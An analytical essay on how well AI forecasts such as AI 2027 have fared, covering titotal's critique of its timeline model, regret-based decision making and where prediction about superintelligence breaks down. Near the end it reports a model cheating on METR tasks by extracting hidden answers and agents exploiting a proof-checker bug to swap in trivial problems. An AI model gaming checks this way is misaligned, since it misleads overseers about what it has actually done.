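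The largest disappointments were in capability. The scenario predicted that AI systems would solve 85 per cent of the programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified test by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes actual progress as surprisingly slow. The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas the authors judged the real lead among the top American companies to be two months at most. Some successes were easy, such as a passage on how companies train models to follow a written set of principles, which the authors admit was already true when they published it.

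One score may have been too harsh, because the authors misjudged the starting point but were roughly right about the direction of change. In early 2025 they overestimated how much AI was helping programmers, as a METR study that found AI tools slowed some experienced programmers down had not yet appeared. By the end of the year, they thought the benefit had risen to about the level they had wrongly assumed at the start. One of them pointed out in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog that this was scored as very little progress, although there had been a good deal.

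The authors used the actual pace of progress, 65 per cent of the scenario's, to revise their dates. In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and ends at 32 months. At the slower pace, it would start at 32 months and end at 49, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected it somewhat later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

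In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent. The simple calculation then gives August 2027 to autumn 2028. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them wrote that company revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February. The leading company's valuation, which they had earlier judged to be rising at 44 per cent of the forecast speed, was roughly back on trend. Such a large revision within five months shows that neither estimate is very reliable. It also doesn't address the more basic criticism of the timeline model used to date the scenario.

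### Older futurists and expert panels

Reviewers disagree about how accurate earlier futurists were. For *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which includes Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku. All those whose predictions he could check had poor records. Luu thought they typically applied a few big ideas to subjects they knew little about. The people he found with better records knew a particular field in depth and examined their past mistakes. But he picked those people from memory, so they are not a fair sample.

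Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, reached a milder verdict the same year in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned Arb to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He argued that their record gives no good reason to dismiss long-range forecasting altogether, though he did not claim that they were reliable.

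Asimov's predictions, which looked 36 years ahead on average, scored an average of 0.82 out of 2 for correctness. That would be a failure for a planner who needed most of them to be right, but so many were right or partly right that the result also counts against the view that nobody can foresee anything that far ahead. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* gives Kokotajlo an average of 1.43 on the same scale (the counts in the table above work out at 1.34), but his predictions looked only one to three years ahead.

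Even when predicting only a year ahead, forecasters who choose their own questions and grade their own answers may be fully right only about half the time. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, makes about ten predictions each year for the following twelve months. By its own grading, 33 of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed.

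Panels of experts have tended to underestimate progress, whereas *AI 2027* overestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, how likely it was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the probability at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

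Over these few years, the scenario writers predicted faster progress than occurred and the expert panels predicted slower progress, so a forecast between the two might have been more accurate than either. This finding covers test scores, money and computing power. Passing a test earlier than expected doesn't mean that the effects on society will also come early, and Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were least accurate about those effects.

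### What nobody has been able to score

Every prediction that these graders marked concerns the time before superintelligence. The 2021 scenario stops in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded events of 2025, a year they had forecast mainly by extending trends. Clark's dated list ends with the first AI system that can design its own successor. A two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, written partly by AI, marks several of his claims about chips and competition but lists the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as "Pending". Hanson's predictions about ems can't be checked because no ems exist.

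A good record before that point is some evidence about what comes after, because a forecaster who understands how AI companies work is more likely to be right about how the transition begins. It is weaker evidence about the later chapters. Kokotajlo and his colleagues needed to know how customers and investors behave to forecast revenue for 2025, but their forecast for autumn 2027 depends on what goals a system like Agent-4 would acquire in training and whether anyone would notice. One reader of the February grading observed that nobody can yet check a claim that a model shares its makers' aims the way they can check a test score.

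Kokotajlo says that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his 2021 essay but more technological change. The essay went from programs that predict text to assistants that carry out tasks. *AI 2027* adds very large organisations of AI systems, systems that never stop learning, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. He told Collier that his earlier success should raise her confidence in the new scenario, though not without limit.

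Some of the later chapters may become testable within a few years. If AI systems take over AI research, graders could check whether events followed the scenario's order and whether progress sped up as much as the authors expected. The endings are harder to score. Almost nobody would be left to compare the story with events after the race ending, though people could still do so after the slowdown.

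## Whether a model that will be wrong is still useful

A forecast can be wrong and still lead to a good decision. Suppose a river is forecast to reach three metres but reaches only two. If it overflows its banks at one and a half metres, people who carried their furniture upstairs were right to do so. In a town with a wall two and a half metres high, the same forecast would have caused a pointless evacuation. A model's usefulness therefore depends on the decisions people make with it as well as on the size of its errors. Every model of the Singularity will be wrong somewhere, and the grading of *AI 2027* found errors in its forecasts for the first year. The critics worry that people will trust such models more than they deserve.

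### Titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timeline

The most detailed criticism of this kind is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. It examines the calculation behind the scenario's dates. That calculation estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", the automated programmer that OpenBrain has by March 2027 in the story.

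The simpler of its two methods extends a trend METR had measured in the time horizons of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 80 per cent, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while a colleague thought a month and a half would be enough.

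The AI 2027 timelines forecast gave a little under half its weight to a curve on which the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the curve has a finite-time singularity. This total does not depend on the starting horizon. Titotal pointed out that a system starting with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach a horizon of more than a trillion years before the same date.

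*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a less capable system is further from the stage at which doublings become easy. This is fair, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the first doubling time and the rate at which later doublings shorten. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, instead of 10 per cent, the curve would need 90 months to reach infinity. The original simulation fixed the reduction at 10 per cent, although Lifland's later version did not.

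Titotal found little justification for the 10 per cent figure. The forecasters had guessed that progress from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as progress from one hour to one week. That guess agrees with 10 per cent, since 0.9 to the power of six is about 0.53, but nobody had measured it. Titotal doubted it, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. The forecasters also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but if anything this meant that progress had been slower than it looked, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

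The forecasters conceded that their reasoning had been "underdeveloped", but they now think the accelerating curve deserved more weight. By their definition, a system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build one with finite resources, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential, though the argument does not establish when. Lifland separately estimated how hard successive doublings would be and concluded that the chosen curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

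Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI tools had made research in 2022 slower than it would have been without AI. This exposed a programming error. Lifland had estimated that AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic research by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. For the half-way point, he meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, which is about 0.87 and gives a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of the multipliers, which gave 3.06.

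Correcting this error alone moved the median date by nine months. After the forecasters dealt with all the faults that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found, the simpler method's median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

Other complaints were that the forecast looked more rigorous than it was. For their second method, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates they had supplied themselves. They replied that the curve had informed those dates, and clarified the text. A widely shared graph of the scenario's progress was a simplified illustration rather than output from the simulation, and its code contained a separate error. The forecasters apologised and added a notice that the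 forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

Titotal ended with six curves, each of which might fit the record given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder would arrive in less than a year, in about ten years, or never. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the eleven data points almost equally well, but by 2030 one was infinite and the other had reached a horizon of a few months. The forecasters liked this part and thought it would have suited their own blog, but they disagreed with Titotal about how to act on it. Titotal objected to people "basing life decisions" on such models and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

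### Probabilities that nobody can justify

Titotal would trust a model with a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to past data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can offer either for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to defend such a number to a sceptic:

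- **Past cases:** Car insurers count accidents among similar drivers, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI.
- **Theory:** Astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with counts of small impacts. No comparable theory covers technical progress and the loss of control over machines.
- **Personal judgement:** A forecaster can ask for trust on the strength of a good record, but a record on common events says almost nothing about skill at judging very rare ones.

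They support the last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by very little. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

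In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the specialists said 12 per cent or more. Months of discussion changed few minds. These differences matter if a government multiplies probability by harm. A 1 per cent risk to eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which could justify almost any restriction, while a 0.01 per cent risk is an expected loss of 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a number it cannot justify to them. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

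The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In the discussion on AI Snake Oil, the authors' newsletter, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a restriction would raise it. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but said they should also do good if it is high. Another reader noted that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which cannot be worked out from a single probability of doom.

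In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm when something unexpected happens. They want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if their assumptions are wrong. Many of their proposals should meet this test, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

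Whether some policies help or harm depends on how AI develops. Allowing companies to release powerful models openly would spread power and strengthen defenders if AI remains an ordinary technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting openness while preparing to change course. That recommendation depends on their view that catastrophic loss of control is the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Resilience reduces the number of decisions that need a forecast, but the decision about open release still needs one.

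They returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which sets out the costs of emergency restrictions. Downes, who disagrees with the argument, quotes their three objections: such measures tend to respond to anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government. These are good reasons for restraint when a society can recover from the first demonstrated harm, but weaker ones if it might not recover from the first serious accident. The models are supposed to help people judge, among other things, whether AI could cause such an accident.

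### From "if" to "then"

Speculation can also do harm by diverting attention. In *If and Then* (2007), which was about nanotechnology and human enhancement, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to arguments that begin with a possible technology and end with a demand for action now. For example, somebody may say that if implants make people far more intelligent, then we must decide today who should receive them. This treats a mere possibility as settled. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, and thought that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect present problems.

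Forecasts of the Singularity are easy to misuse in this way. A reader may grant that AI systems could take over AI research, accept for the sake of argument that they acquire dangerous goals, and be alarmed by the ending without having multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to it.

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a ban on speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. In her view, people should direct their concern wherever it does most to promote what is valuable, which depends only partly on how likely a scenario is. For example, a household may sensibly insure against a fire that will probably never happen but leave a dripping tap unrepaired.

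Roache is right that an unlikely problem can deserve more attention than a likely one. But a householder knows roughly how often houses burn down, and someone comparing a possible intelligence explosion with present harms from AI has no such figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore weakens her reply. It also weakens Nordmann's argument, because dismissing a future as incredible means giving it a very low probability.

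### Choices that already contain a forecast

*AI 2027*'s forecasters defend flawed models by pointing out that people can't avoid acting on some view of the future. Lifland's example is a student deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AI in effect assumes that it won't transform legal work for a long time, while one who avoids every expensive commitment assumes that it might do so soon. Titotal's advice to plan for extreme uncertainty doesn't settle the student's choice, because it can mean many things. A student who thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years has a good reason to enrol, but one who gives some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies might not.

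A government that approves a power station with a forty-year life has assumed something about how much electricity data centres will use, whether or not anyone wrote the assumption down. Anyone who tries to steer the Singularity has also made assumptions about it, as Bostrom argued.

Another advantage of an explicit model over a hunch is that other people can correct it. Titotal could find the programming error because the forecasters had published their code. Another blogger recalls in *The practical value of flawed models* that, while exploring the same code, they set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. But corrections may not reach everyone who saw the original. Nearly a million people had visited the scenario's website within weeks of its release, and many of them will never have heard that the median had moved by more than two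 years.

How much such a correction matters depends on the decision. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L when an event happens, it is worth taking when the event's probability is greater than C/L. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5 is worthwhile above 20 per cent, so it was justified at 55 per cent and is still justified at 30. If it prevents a loss of only 2.5, the threshold is 40 per cent and the correction reverses the decision. A commenter on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends working out such thresholds first, since a probability of catastrophe matters only for particular decisions. Sometimes this shows that a very rough estimate is enough.

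### What can wait for better advisers

A government might accept all this and still postpone its preparations because it expects superintelligent AI systems to give it far better advice later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems to later AI systems, but not all. They expect an intelligence explosion to bring many difficult decisions in quick succession, about matters such as new weapons, the concentration of power, claims to resources in space and the moral status of digital minds.

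A problem can wait if it will still be solvable when trustworthy AI help arrives. Some problems, such as new weapons, might arrive before that help does. Early events could also remove the option of solving a problem later. For example, someone who used early AI systems to seize power would then control what later systems were asked to do. Some preparations also take a long time, because legislatures and international negotiations run at human speed. Other agreements are easier to reach early, since countries may be more willing to share the resources of space while none of them knows which will get there first.

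MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine a century of progress squeezed into a decade. About 80 months passed between the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and the bombing of Hiroshima. At ten times the pace, governments would have had eight months to understand the discovery and agree on controls.

This way of sorting problems depends mainly on the order of events, so errors in dates affect it less. If every stage of *AI 2027* came two years late, a problem that arrived before good AI advice would still arrive before it. The order could also be wrong. An AI system might be clever enough to advise a government long before anybody had good reason to trust its advice.

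### Testing a policy against many models

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for using models without trusting any of them. They described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. People now call it robust decision making. (Steven Popper is no relation to the argument about new knowledge, which was Karl Popper's.)

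Analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the best policy. In robust decision making, they start with the policies and use a computer to work out how each would perform in a very large number of possible futures based on different assumptions. They then calculate a policy's regret in every future, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy. They look for a policy with small regret across a wide range of futures, search for the futures in which it does badly, revise it to cope with them, and repeat the process.

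The revised policy is often one that changes as evidence comes in. For example, Lempert and his colleagues considered strict pollution limits that the government would relax if they cost too much. The limits would stay in force if clean technology proved cheap, and relaxing them would prevent serious economic damage if it did not.

Titotal's six curves would suit this method. A government could ask how a plan for testing AI systems performs if the superhuman coder arrives next year, in ten years or never, without having to choose between the curves. A model with a doubtful curve is then useful as one of many tests of the plan, as long as the others do not share its assumptions.

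Suppose a government must either wait or prepare for the Singularity. It considers three futures and scores each choice in arbitrary units, where lower is worse. These numbers are invented.

| Future | Result of waiting | Result of preparing | Regret of waiting | Regret of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| A slow transition | −20 | −8 | 12 | 0 |
| A fast transition | −100 | −60 | 40 | 0 |

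In the fast transition, for example, waiting gives −100 and preparing gives −60, so waiting has a regret of 40. The largest regret is 40 for waiting and 5 for preparing. A government that wants to keep its largest regret small should prepare, and it can conclude this without assigning probabilities to the futures.

### A future nobody listed

Adding a fourth future that nobody had thought of can reverse the choice. In this future, waiting gives 0 and preparing gives −50, perhaps because the preparations created a powerful new authority that later did great harm. The regrets are therefore 0 for waiting and 50 for preparing. Across all four futures, the largest regret is now 40 for waiting and 50 for preparing, so the same rule now favours waiting. This happens even though none of the original numbers has changed and nobody has shown that the new future is likely.

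Part of the trouble is that the rule gives a remote possibility as much influence as a probable one. If the first three futures are equally likely, preparing beats waiting by about 15.7 units on average. Waiting is better only if the fourth future is more than about 24 per cent likely. Even a rough estimate of its probability could therefore keep a far-fetched future from deciding the choice. A comment on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* makes a similar argument. It interprets the advice not to rely on probabilities as a rule of choosing the option with the best worst case across a set of possible probability distributions, and argues that a model is still worth building because it narrows that set.

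The government could also look for a third option. Suppose it can make preparations that are easy to cancel, with results of −3, −12, −70 and −10 in the four futures. This is never the best choice, but its regrets are 3, 4, 10 and 10, and the largest of these is far below the largest regret of either original option. LawAI, a legal research institute, also recommends that governments keep their options open, given how little anyone knows about what transformative AI will do. Its argument assumes a real possibility of such AI within ten years, which is again a forecast. Keeping options open also takes work. *Radical Optionality*, which makes the same proposal, warns that deep uncertainty tempts people to delay, and that delay has its own risks.

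We know the cancellable plan works well in the fourth future because somebody described that future and worked out the plan's result. A computer can combine a model's variables in millions of ways, but it can't test a variable that nobody included, so a "robust" plan is robust only across the futures on the list. According to the argument from greater minds, a superintelligence's decisions will often depend on variables that nobody included.

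The comparison can still be useful even if it omits futures nobody has imagined. A future that would be equally bad whatever the government did adds no regret to either option, so it leaves the choice unchanged. Other futures would favour one option. A fifth future, in which waiting gives −200 and preparing gives 0, would raise the largest regret of waiting to 200 and make preparing the better of the original two options again. Someone who has no idea whether the missing futures mostly resemble the fourth or the fifth has no reason to favour either option because of them. This ignorance is not a reason to wait, because waiting can also have unimagined consequences.

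The futures missing from the list may strongly favour one plan rather than cancel out, without anyone knowing it. A careful comparison of the listed futures would then give the wrong answer. The government can reduce this danger by asking people with very different views to add to the list, and by watching for events that fit none of the listed futures and revising the plan when they occur. Revising the plan works only if the surprise comes slowly enough for people to notice it and leaves them able to act.

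## Where the line has been drawn

Writers on the Singularity disagree about where the boundary of prediction lies. The boundary matters because a government can revise its plan only while it can see far enough ahead to notice that the plan is failing. Some writers place it at an event, the automation of AI research. Others say it depends on the forecaster, the theory behind the forecast or the kind of question. Hanson denied that there is a sharp boundary.

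### When AI research no longer needs people

Clark puts the boundary where AI systems can build their successors without human help, because the records that forecasters rely on end there. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of AI design, large groups of cooperating systems, and AI that improves AI. They note that a forecaster can fit a model to past data only for the first route. AI that improves AI has no historical precedent.

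One weakness of this boundary is that people are leaving the process gradually. On 5 November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers still controlled the work, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part in it. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Like their earlier fourfold estimate, this probably overstates the effect on research as a whole.

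Different thresholds give different dates. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic drew its line for recursive self-improvement (RSI) at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company did not believe it had reached that point. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it since has. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. Even if Cotra is right, Clark's line, which requires research with no people, would still be ahead. Forecasts made before the acceleration were too low, though still of some value. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

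The threshold also concerns only the design of AI systems. When an AI system first designs its successor alone, a power station will still take as long to build as it did the day before. Forecasts about electricity supply would therefore stay useful for longer than forecasts about software, perhaps much longer.

### A horizon for each observer

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's claims, the AI researcher Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity". He argued that a horizon implies an observer and that people can reach it at many different points, though its position always eludes them. He thought the Singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had never had a working model of how technology and society develop together. A future with more and smarter machines would look about as confusing to them as the present. Research organisations, meanwhile,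 might build better models of the whole system than anyone had before, so the horizon could move away for some people while it came closer for others.

Two equally able forecasters would disagree about Anthropic's progress next year if one had seen more of the company's models. Zvi writes that someone who knows only the public models can argue that progress took one step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the unreleased models rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

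But a horizon recedes only for someone who keeps moving, as Moravec hoped to do by riding the curve of progress. People may be unable to keep up if machines make discoveries faster than anyone can learn about them. Chislenko's idea also gives no way to work out how far ahead someone can see. One person's confusion doesn't support the event horizon thesis either, because the thesis is true only if even the best-informed forecaster can't see past the Singularity.

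### Where social science stops applying

Economists and psychologists study agents with one body and one life, who want roughly what people want and cannot copy themselves. Hanson stayed close to such agents in *The Age of Em* by filling his future with copies of human minds. A forecaster who shares his approach would draw the line where the most important decision-makers no longer resemble people.

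Yudkowsky drew the line very strictly in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He wrote that our default assumptions about life ultimately rest on evolution, the laws of physics at everyday scales, or game theory among mortals, and that none of these would survive. He concluded that anyone who argues about life after the Singularity must be able to program the argument into an AI that starts with no assumptions. Broderick, in the same exchange, also thought the lessons of history might become useless, but that game theory and physics might be exceptions.

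Yudkowsky's test is useful even to people who reject his conclusion, because some social science passes it. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that demand can fall as prices rise even if buyers choose at random. Suppose each shopper has £100 and spends a random part of it on bread, with every amount equally likely. The average shopper spends £50, which buys 50 loaves at £1 each but only 25 at £2. The result depends on the limited budget, not on what shoppers want, so it could also apply to machines that buy energy with limited funds.

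The weakness of this boundary is that each theory stops applying at a different place, and a forecaster may not know which theory to use. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear what machine societies would look like, but they imagine two kinds: vast collectives of nearly identical systems that share everything they learn and cooperate almost completely, and very varied systems that organise themselves through something like a market. Price theory would describe much of the market, but in a world of collectives it would describe only the dealings between collectives.

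### Sorting by type of question

Another proposal is that rates, limits and outcomes can be predicted but particular inventions, institutions and values cannot, because many different inventions can produce the same rate of progress, just as many different moves can win the same game. Genewein and colleagues report that "scaling laws", curves fitted to the performance of small models, have often predicted the performance of much larger models of the same family. But they call it "near impossible" to predict a true change of paradigm, such as a completely new design for AI systems.

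They also say that nobody can tell today whether a superintelligence will cure all kinds of disease or achieve fusion power. Limits on exact solutions do little to settle this, because an approximate solution may be enough. Researchers may have to find that approximate solution and run it to learn how good it can be and how much computing it needs.

The two sides are linked. A new design for AI systems could change the rate of progress, and the outcome of a superintelligence's actions depends on its values. Scaling laws have also failed in some settings. How detailed a prediction is may matter more than its subject. The prediction that AI companies will still need electricity in 2030 is fairly safe, even though it is about institutions. A model's exact test score next March is hard to predict, even if the general rate of improvement is well known.

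### Confidence that only decays

If there is no line, forecasts simply become less reliable the further ahead they extend. Figures from Genewein and colleagues can illustrate this. They estimate the yearly growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

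Each factor is uncertain. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year from the other two. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as one cited estimate suggests, the total would be 22.5-fold. A range of 5 to 20 is therefore a reasonable illustration. The table shows effective compute at each rate as a multiple of today's.

| Years ahead | 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 20 times a year | Fastest result divided by slowest |
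|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 64 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 | 3.2 million | 1,024 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10 billion | 10 trillion | about 1 million |

The spread in the forecast after t years is a factor of 4^t, so after ten years the forecaster is uncertain by six orders of magnitude, even though the calculation involves no incomprehensible mind. A planner who can tolerate a hundredfold spread can look about 3.3 years ahead. Narrowing the range to between 7 and 14 times a year would double this to about 6.6 years.

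The spread is so wide partly because the rate is fixed but unknown, so each year's error adds to the last. If the rate varied independently from year to year within the same range, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the typical spread after ten years would be about two orders of magnitude. But forecasters could measure a fixed rate in the first year and then predict later years much more accurately.

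Genewein and colleagues warn that under such growth the mean or median forecast "may not be very informative for decision-making". If the three rates in the table are equally likely, the median after ten years is 10 billion, but this is wrong by a factor of about a thousand if the slowest or fastest rate is correct. The mean is about 3.4 trillion, almost all of it due to the fastest rate. Genewein and colleagues recommend keeping several quantitative models, including some that estimate their own uncertainty, and combining their forecasts. They also recommend tracking the main indicators and revising predictions often.

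How much uncertainty about compute affects predictions of what AI can do depends on how capability grows with compute. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds one equal step in capability, ten years would bring between 7 and 13 steps, a difference of less than a factor of two. If capability grows in proportion to compute, the high estimate of capability would be a million times the low one. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between.

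The idea that confidence only decays depends on the forecaster having the right variables, and this is its main weakness. An equation for effective compute could suddenly become irrelevant if someone invented a kind of AI that hardly depended on compute.

### Why forecasters do not know

People often treat three causes of ignorance about the future as one: compounding error, missing measurements, and choices nobody could have conceived of. The table of growth rates illustrates compounding error. Missing measurements can make the future look just as hard to predict, even when the facts needed to predict it already exist.

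Since 8 May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a system's ability, testers need both tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and METR was running out of tasks that the best systems couldn't do. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) had noted that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

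METR updated its tests on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding, and METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Better tests can therefore restore some of the lost ability to measure progress, though the title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

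A precise test can also measure the wrong thing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares test results with records of real work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, AI systems completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear or unsolvable requests. Estimates based on test scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is partly because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may finish much sooner. METR (2026) had warned in January that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

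Sometimes the measurements exist but the public cannot see them. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but Rodriguez reports that the company redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure. Publishing that reasoning would let the public know more without any advance in forecasting.

Genewein and colleagues describe a case study that comes close to an example of choices nobody could have conceived. Experimenters asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents then reported the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The checker's designers had not anticipated the trick, but people understood it easily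 afterwards, and a more careful designer might have thought of it. The event horizon thesis requires choices that no human could have listed beforehand.

Whether AI systems will make such choices depends partly on whether they can form concepts that people lack. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts. A present-day model trained only on texts written before Newton would very probably not reach general relativity. If Lerchner is right, a superintelligence of this type would surprise us through its speed, memory and numbers. Genewein and colleagues consider the question open, and think systems might overcome this limit by learning directly from raw data and experiments.

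A forecaster who knew the exact growth rates and had every company's records would no longer face two of the three causes, compounding error and missing measurements. Anything the forecaster still could not foresee would be due to the third, new choices. Only this third cause supports the event horizon thesis, and it makes an outcome unpredictable only if the outcome depends on which choice the superintelligence makes.

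### Eight questions

Another of the 1998 commentators proposed collecting all Singularity scenarios, finding the assumptions they differ on and turning each assumption into a question. Starting from questions also makes it easier to choose a model. For example, METR (2026) found in January that time horizons had doubled every 196 days over its full record, which implies roughly a 13-fold increase in two years. The same trend can't be used to predict who will own the systems.

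| Question | Kind of model | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| How much will effective compute grow in five years? | A growth equation, with a range from about 3,000-fold to 3 million-fold | A collapse in investment, or a new kind of AI that needs far less compute |
| How much longer will the software tasks be that AI systems can complete in two years? | An extrapolation of METR's time horizons | Tests that are too easy for the best systems, or that differ too much from real work |
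| Will AI research keep speeding up once it needs no people? | A feedback equation based on the returns to research, r | A fall in r below 1, or experiments that need ever more chips |
| Will any machine play provably perfect chess? | A limit on searching every possible game | A proof that makes most of the search unnecessary |
| Will a superintelligence get its way against much weaker opponents? | An inference from its goals | A mistake about the goals, a rival of equal ability, or a goal that nobody can achieve |
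| Will machine-run companies use less energy when its price rises? | Price theory, assuming only a limited budget | A single collective that owns all the energy and has no need to trade |
| Who will control the first superintelligence? | Several scenarios with different assumptions | An error in a step that all the scenarios share, or a participant that none of them includes |
| What will a superintelligence's most important invention be? | None, though exploratory engineering can show that some devices are possible | Any invention that depends on a concept people do not yet have |
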